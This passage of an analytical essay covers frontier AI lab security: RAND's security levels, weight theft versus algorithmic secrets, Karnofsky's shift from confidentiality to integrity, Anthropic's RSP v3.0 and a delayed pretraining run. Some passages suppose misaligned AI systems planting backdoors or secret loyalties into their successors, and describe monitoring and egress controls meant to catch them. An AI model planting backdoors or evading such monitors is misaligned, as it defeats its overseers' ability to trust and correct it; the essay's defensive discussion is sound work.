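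Fifteen months later, Lisa Thiergart, co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, saw only modest progress. She estimated in *Security* (Thiergart, 2025) that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further back. Both estimates are informed guesses by people who want more spending on security. Thiergart also explained why companies cannot simply copy a government programme. Many of their engineers are not US citizens, security clearances take too long, and few researchers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

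Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, accepted most of this but drew a more hopeful conclusion. His *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* responded to people who thought that developers could not protect AI from capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. He agreed that no company could accept measures that halved its speed while its closest competitor was a few months behind. He proposed that companies concentrate on protecting the weights of their most important models, and that governments and philanthropists help pay for better hardware and for secure software that any developer could use.

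Brundage pointed out that states keep nuclear weapons both guarded and ready for use, and that a few organisations protect the cryptographic keys that much of the internet depends on. These examples show that people can use something valuable while protecting it from theft. They are less helpful for estimating the cost of securing an AI model, because a cryptographic key is tiny and can stay in a vault, whereas a company has to load a model's weights onto many chips to serve its customers.

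Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, treated the slowdown from tighter security as a collective action problem in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a 10 percent slowdown may hurt one company competing with others, but if every American company accepts it, the country keeps 90 percent of its speed and a lead that theft would otherwise wipe out. He thought the necessary security would require government help, since companies cannot vet staff or punish leaks as a state can.

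Some sceptics with experience of high-security work expect companies to refuse the isolation and supply-chain measures, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. They also doubt that any measures could protect a file in constant use from a state's top-priority operation for two years, and would rather prepare for the consequences of a theft. The companies' record so far supports the sceptics' expectation that they will adopt weaker measures. RAND's 2026 design is evidence that sufficient protection is possible, though it is still only a design.

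### Which thieves to plan for

The most demanding standard comes from people who expect AI to speed up AI research. Some of them want SL5 for model weights by the time AI makes that research about ten times faster. They want the same protection soon afterwards for algorithmic secrets, and against intruders who use a model without stealing it, such as a foreign government secretly running weapons research on the company's own computers. Under one version of the standard, a top-priority Chinese operation should have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years.

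They set the bar so high because a model that can do AI research would help a thief build the next one. Aschenbrenner wrote that the scenario that most kept him up at night was perhaps China stealing such a model, which it could then use to automate its own research even if it had been far behind.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) relied on security for a narrower purpose: keeping weights from "rogue actors", by which they meant terrorists and small pariah states. They expected the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that seemed about to give one of them dominance, an arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Keeping weights from terrorists alone would require SL3. But North Korea is also a small pariah state, and RAND cited estimates that it spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, so even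 this narrower purpose probably requires SL4.

The two approaches conflict over sabotage. RAND's 2024 scale concerns confidentiality (keeping others from reading or copying a system). The Task Force's draft also covers integrity (keeping others from secretly altering the system) and keeping the system running. Thiergart argued that protection against sabotage matters even if China catches up, because each side will have more reason to sabotage the other as AI takes over AI research. But if no rival could sabotage a data centre, its owner would no longer face the threat that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on to restrain it.

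### Large files and small ideas

Aschenbrenner thought companies were wrong to prioritize protecting model weights over algorithmic secrets, which he said needed top security years earlier. He argued that stealing GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much, but that in 2024 companies were already discovering the methods they would use to build human-level AI. He thought having these secrets was worth as much as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. Brundage, by contrast, suspected that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, and noted that they are useful only to someone with the hardware to apply them.

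Output limits protect a model's weights less well when more people use the model. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each is a two-terabyte file. If hardware lets only 10 kilobytes a second out of the enclave, copying the file takes more than six years. The same limit allows enough text for roughly 400 people reading at once, so a research team could still use the model. A public service might need a thousand times as much output, and at that rate someone could copy the file in a little over two days. This may be one reason RAND's experts argued so heatedly about whether output limits are practical.

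Such a limit doesn't protect an idea that someone can explain in two sentences. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* makes the same comparison, noting that nobody can memorise terabytes of weights or pass them on by word of mouth. A company can also keep its weights in a few places and let staff use them through a restricted interface. But its other secrets are in code, documents, messages and the heads of its researchers, who need to discuss them to do their jobs and may later work for a competitor.

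Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale to these secrets. They counted 44 ways to steal the secrets, and the experts they consulted worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or a party. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that no one person has all of it. At the highest security level, researchers could not work remotely, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. These measures would be hard on a laboratory whose researchers make progress by combining each other's ideas.

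Aschenbrenner believed that companies could keep their secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people need the key details of any one breakthrough, and some trading firms already protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour. He also expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. In 2026 the best Chinese models were months behind. Leaks of the kind he warned about could explain this, but so could distillation and independent discovery. Rivals can also work out some ideas from a product's behaviour. DeepSeek, for example, published a reasoning model a few months after OpenAI had shown a similar approach.

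A thief can use stolen weights immediately, without further research, while a stolen secret can improve every model the thief later trains. Strong security for weights alone would therefore help protect a lead from immediate loss, but it would do less to preserve that lead for years.

### Rules and known thefts by late 2026

Developers had begun to use RAND's scale in their own rules, though not consistently. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended about SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. The SL5 Task Force would require SL5 for models that can automate AI research.

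The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and does not tie them to RAND's levels. A model that reaches High requires layered defences, restricted access and independent audits. OpenAI had not yet written a security standard for Critical, but it committed to halting further development of any model at that level until it had one. Anthropic's policy has its own levels, and ASL-3 was the first to require much more security.

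California's and New York's laws fall well short of the licence with minimum security requirements that Karnofsky wanted in 2023. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification, but it sets no minimum level of security. Developers must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign government could quietly copy a model without triggering that duty. New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to follow the Californian law closely, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

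The confirmed losses are smaller than the ones Karnofsky feared. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared them with researchers, and in early 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a Mistral model. Both leaks began with outsiders who had legitimate access.

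The clearest theft of secrets was at Google, where the engineer Linwei Ding took more than 500 confidential files about its AI chips and data centres. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He was the kind of insider SL3 should stop, and he worked at a company that many people consider a leader in security.

No leading developer has publicly confirmed that a state stole its best model's weights. That is weak reassurance, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected such a theft had already happened.

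## What Anthropic's attempt showed and how Karnofsky changed his view

Anthropic was the first AI company to write something like strong security into its own rules. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea behind those rules, the responsible scaling policy, while working with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, in 2023. Such a policy sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, and which precautions the company should have in place before it builds or releases a model with those abilities. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

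Karnofsky hoped such policies would make companies prepare in time, because missing a published target is embarrassing. He also hoped governments would later require whatever precautions the companies had shown to be workable. He has said that getting companies to pause on their own was never a main aim. METR's first description of the idea allowed a company to carry on in some circumstances if less careful rivals were rushing ahead, provided it admitted that its own work was no longer safe.

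### What ASL-3 protected against

Anthropic ranked its precautions in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a security standard. It designed ASL-3 security to keep most attackers from stealing a model's weights, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and states running broad, untargeted hacking campaigns. ASL-3 did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. Anthropic left those to ASL-4, so ASL-3 was only a step towards what Karnofsky meant by strong security.

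Anthropic's (2026) version history of the policy lists the measures the company planned in October 2024. Researchers would use tools that gave them no direct access to the weights, and anyone who needed access would have to justify it and get a colleague's approval. The company would also plant fake weights as bait for intruders and sweep its offices for listening devices.

Anthropic put much of its effort into what it calls egress bandwidth controls, limits on outgoing data like those in the SL5 draft. These limits slow down intruders who have already broken in, and may set off an alarm if an intruder sends too much data at once.

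Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model would not help novices build chemical or biological weapons. On 14 May, it had narrowed the range of attackers the standard covered. The earlier version left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one left out all sophisticated insiders. The standard was now weaker on this point than RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates.

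Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after its adoption, and made it his main focus when he joined full-time. In February 2026 he said ASL-3 had had mixed effects on security. He thought it was good that the policy had prompted a concerted effort across the company and built up its capacity faster. He considered the limits on outgoing data a reasonable bet, though open to debate. But he worried that a few prominent measures had drawn effort away from what he called the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all kinds of attack.

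He also said the staff were confused about the goal. Some believed that even a skilled engineer with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which he thought unrealistic in the time available. Others believed the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, and he thought Anthropic probably met that lower bar even without limits on outgoing data. The May 2025 amendment settled on the lower bar, but only in the month when Anthropic declared that it had met the standard.

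No outsider can check most of this. Karnofsky was also defending a new version of the policy that he had led, so he had a reason to stress the old one's faults. Still, he was admitting weaknesses in his employer's security work and accepted some of the blame for them.

By contrast, he thought the policy had clearly worked against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get forbidden answers from a model. Defending against them involved many departments with other priorities, and a published goal gave people a reason to cooperate. He concluded that a target motivates a company best when it is ambitious but achievable.

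### Why he turned against ASL-4

Anthropic never spelled out ASL-4 in detail, but its staff generally understood that the higher levels would require protection against state-backed programmes. In early 2026 the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such protection ready by then. Anthropic would have to pause development, perhaps for years, or prioritise security so heavily that the effect would be similar, for example by deploying its models only in very limited settings.

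Karnofsky cited RAND's 2024 conclusion that SL5 was not yet possible. That supports him on the hardest case, in which the best-resourced states make stealing a model's weights a top priority. It supports him less on ASL-4, which Williams and Freund equate with RAND's SL4, because RAND did not call that level impossible. For SL4 he relied on his own judgement of what a company could do in two years while still competing at the frontier.

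Karnofsky opposed Anthropic slowing down alone to reach the standard, for two main reasons. He thought some companies not far behind would welcome a pause as an opportunity. He also thought a pause would fail to alert others to the danger, because of a "grey zone" in which a developer can't show that the risk is low or convince others that it is high. Nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that its models posed a high risk of helping novices to build weapons. Karnofsky expected that if Anthropic stopped work over a danger it could not demonstrate, most people would think it was raising a false alarm.

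Karnofsky thought the prospect of ASL-4 was meanwhile doing harm. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement would not take effect soon. They also felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model had not reached the threshold, because concluding that it had could have forced the company to stop. He did not think they had made unreasonable judgments, but said he had felt the pressure himself.

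In 2023 Karnofsky argued that security is not binary, since each extra month a thief needs is worth something. A rule that requires protection against states before a company may proceed does not reward partial progress, so his later preference for steady improvement fits his original argument better than the rule did. He did change his view of how much to ask for. He said that even in 2023 he thought companies could not make weights safe from states if powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported the goal anyway because he expected companies to object to whatever was unachievable and to work something out later. He did not expect people to treat the policies as hard promises that would be difficult to revise.

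He also took responsibility for emphasising the security of weights. He still called it "extremely important", but said he now had a better sense of how hard it is to achieve against the strongest attackers. It was no longer obvious to him that it should come first.

### Protecting a model from sabotage

Karnofsky had already suggested an alternative in July 2025, when he recorded 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. When Wiblin asked him about the next frontier in security, Karnofsky said he was no security expert, but had been thinking about moving the emphasis from extreme confidentiality (preventing theft) to extreme integrity (preventing sabotage). An attacker might disable the model, give it a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret signal sets off), or give it a secret loyalty to someone other than its apparent owner.

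Karnofsky asked Wiblin to imagine ten companies with similarly capable models. If three of them make their weights impossible to steal, the world is hardly safer, because a state will steal from one of the other seven. Confidentiality brings almost no benefit until all ten have it. But if an attacker has sabotaged seven of the ten models, the three sound ones are very valuable, because without them nobody would have a model they could trust. Each company that protects its model's integrity adds to the benefit, whatever the others do. If a company could also prove that its model was sound, customers would have a reason to choose it, and that model would come to do more of the world's work.

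The case against confidentiality depends on the ten models being about equally good. Suppose one company is four months ahead of the other nine, which have no security. If it protects its weights, a thief can steal only a model that is four months behind, so its security sets the thief back by up to four months. When the leading companies are close together, as they were in 2025 and 2026, that is a small gain for a great expense. The case against confidentiality is also weaker for algorithmic secrets, because each company may have some that the others lack.

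Karnofsky's proposal to protect the integrity of models needs a way to show that a model is sound as well as a way to keep it sound. The three sound models are much less useful if nobody knows which they are, because a customer who picks one of the ten at random has a 70 percent chance of getting a sabotaged one.

Karnofsky also had AI attackers in mind. Once AI systems do most of the research at a company, they will be well placed to put backdoors or secret loyalties into their successors. A rule that keeps any one person or program from secretly changing a training run protects against both a foreign spy and a misaligned AI. Such a rule serves both alignment and security, which Karnofsky had treated as separate tasks in his 2023 posts.

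Wiblin raised Hendrycks and colleagues' idea that fear of sabotage might restrain an arms race. Karnofsky thought this was possible, but just as possible that both sides would suspect sabotage and go ahead anyway, each afraid that the other would take the risk first. He expected that if AI arrived soon, everyone would remain fairly vulnerable to sabotage whatever they did.

### What version 3.0 changed

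Karnofsky started pushing for a new policy in February 2025, and Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separated what it planned to do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It said it would promote the industry-wide recommendations but could not commit to following them alone.

For security, this meant that Anthropic kept its promise to maintain ASL-3 protections but included SL4 only among the recommendations. It also dropped language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund pointed out that Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if competitors did not match it, but now starts from a lower one, which it will raise if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor's better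 precautions if it can do so at similar cost.

The official reason was a collective action problem, in which a careful company that slowed down alone would fall behind and lose its influence. Karnofsky, however, told Wiblin that the race is not a coordination failure, because many of the people in it do not believe in the risks and would not slow down even if everyone else did. If he is right, Anthropic is unlikely to reach SL4 by following its competitors' example, and would need either a large lead or a law.

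Anthropic also began to publish Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. The roadmap lists dated goals that the company describes as ambitious but achievable. The goals are not hard commitments, though Anthropic says that falling short would reflect badly on it. Karnofsky compared the change to running a 5K, where a runner does better by aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

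### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many people who worry about AI risk saw version 3.0 as a broken promise. Some said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly assured them the policy would bind the company, and that people had made career decisions on that basis. They argued that a policy the company can rewrite whenever it becomes inconvenient was never a commitment. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the new text as leaving almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but judges for itself whether the argument is good.

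Critics also accused Karnofsky of contradicting his earlier writing on what he called if-then commitments, in which he described companies promising that "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development" until the right precautions were in place. He had also written that such policies might win much broader support for a conditional pause than for an immediate one. He replied that he had always expected the policies to work through regulation, and that he had generally discussed escape clauses alongside the commitments. His earlier writing supports both points, because the same piece suggests wording for a clause that would free a company from its commitment if a rival was close to building more capable models. But someone who read only the promise to delay would reasonably have thought it was firm, and Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression.

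He was less willing to accept the charge about career decisions. He guessed there was some truth in it, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Some critics suggested that Anthropic could have kept the old policy until it had to use the escape clause. He thought that would have been worse, because other companies would have learned that they could drop such promises at the last moment without alarming anyone. He did not permanently rule out a unilateral pause. He had written a private document on the circumstances that might justify one, but had very low confidence that he could define them well enough to commit to them in advance.

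Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred that the company be honest about this rather than make a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without publishing anything like the Roadmap or the Risk Reports. They noted that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

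Some critics argued that if no company can afford protection against states on its own, then by Anthropic's own logic, Anthropic should push hard for laws that require such protection of every company. They thought it wasn't doing enough. Other critics said that political will depends partly on what the leading companies tell the public. Karnofsky agreed that the matter could not be left to the companies, and said he was disappointed by how little interest there was in sufficient regulation. His defenders answered that publishing risk assessments and industry-wide recommendations is a way to bring about such laws.

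### The Roadmap and the delayed training run

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. It clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate, let the trust that oversees the company request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and redefined its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic mentioned no new security standard in its summaries of these changes.

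The Roadmap had more to do with security. In the October 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) set itself two main security goals. By 1 January 2027 it wants to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all its critical development work and AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AIs. By 1 July 2027 it wants to have made a strong majority of the improvements on a long list covering its systems, the kind of ordinary work that Karnofsky feared it had neglected.

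Anthropic had also promised "moonshot" projects aimed at the world's best-resourced attackers, much like the exotic setups Karnofsky asked companies to try in 2023. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes two of them:

- **An isolated research environment.** Anthropic would build a very small copy of its working systems under extreme security, to see what the loss of productivity would be. In May 2026 it moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September, in order to put people on ordinary security. It was then sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had working prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not concentrated on the physical security that was part of the original goal.
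- **Inference verification.** Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs really come from a particular set of weights. An attacker who secretly swapped or altered the weights after training would then give themselves away. Along the way the company began to sign all its internal model traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault.

The second project acts on Karnofsky's interest in integrity, but it covers only part of the problem. If someone plants a backdoor during training, the official weights will contain it, and the outputs will still pass the check.

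Anthropic thought it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The Roadmap does not include the broad programme of security improvements among the goals the company expects to have met by then. The models most valuable to a thief could therefore exist before Anthropic has finished those improvements.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wanted to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had, according to the passage on the delay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It put off pretraining, the first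 and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

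Anthropic slowed down unilaterally, partly to protect its weights, though Karnofsky had argued at the company against committing to such a slowdown. The decision is consistent with his view, since he objected to promising a pause in advance and to a pause that might last years. It shows that Anthropic's leaders still thought the security of weights worth a real sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Karnofsky had predicted that a unilateral pause would help rivals raise money and recruit. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, though investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter.

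Some readers suspected that the company gave up little by delaying. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project favored pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. A run that starts in January will begin about six months before Anthropic's target date for its broad security improvements, although it will take some time to produce weights worth stealing.
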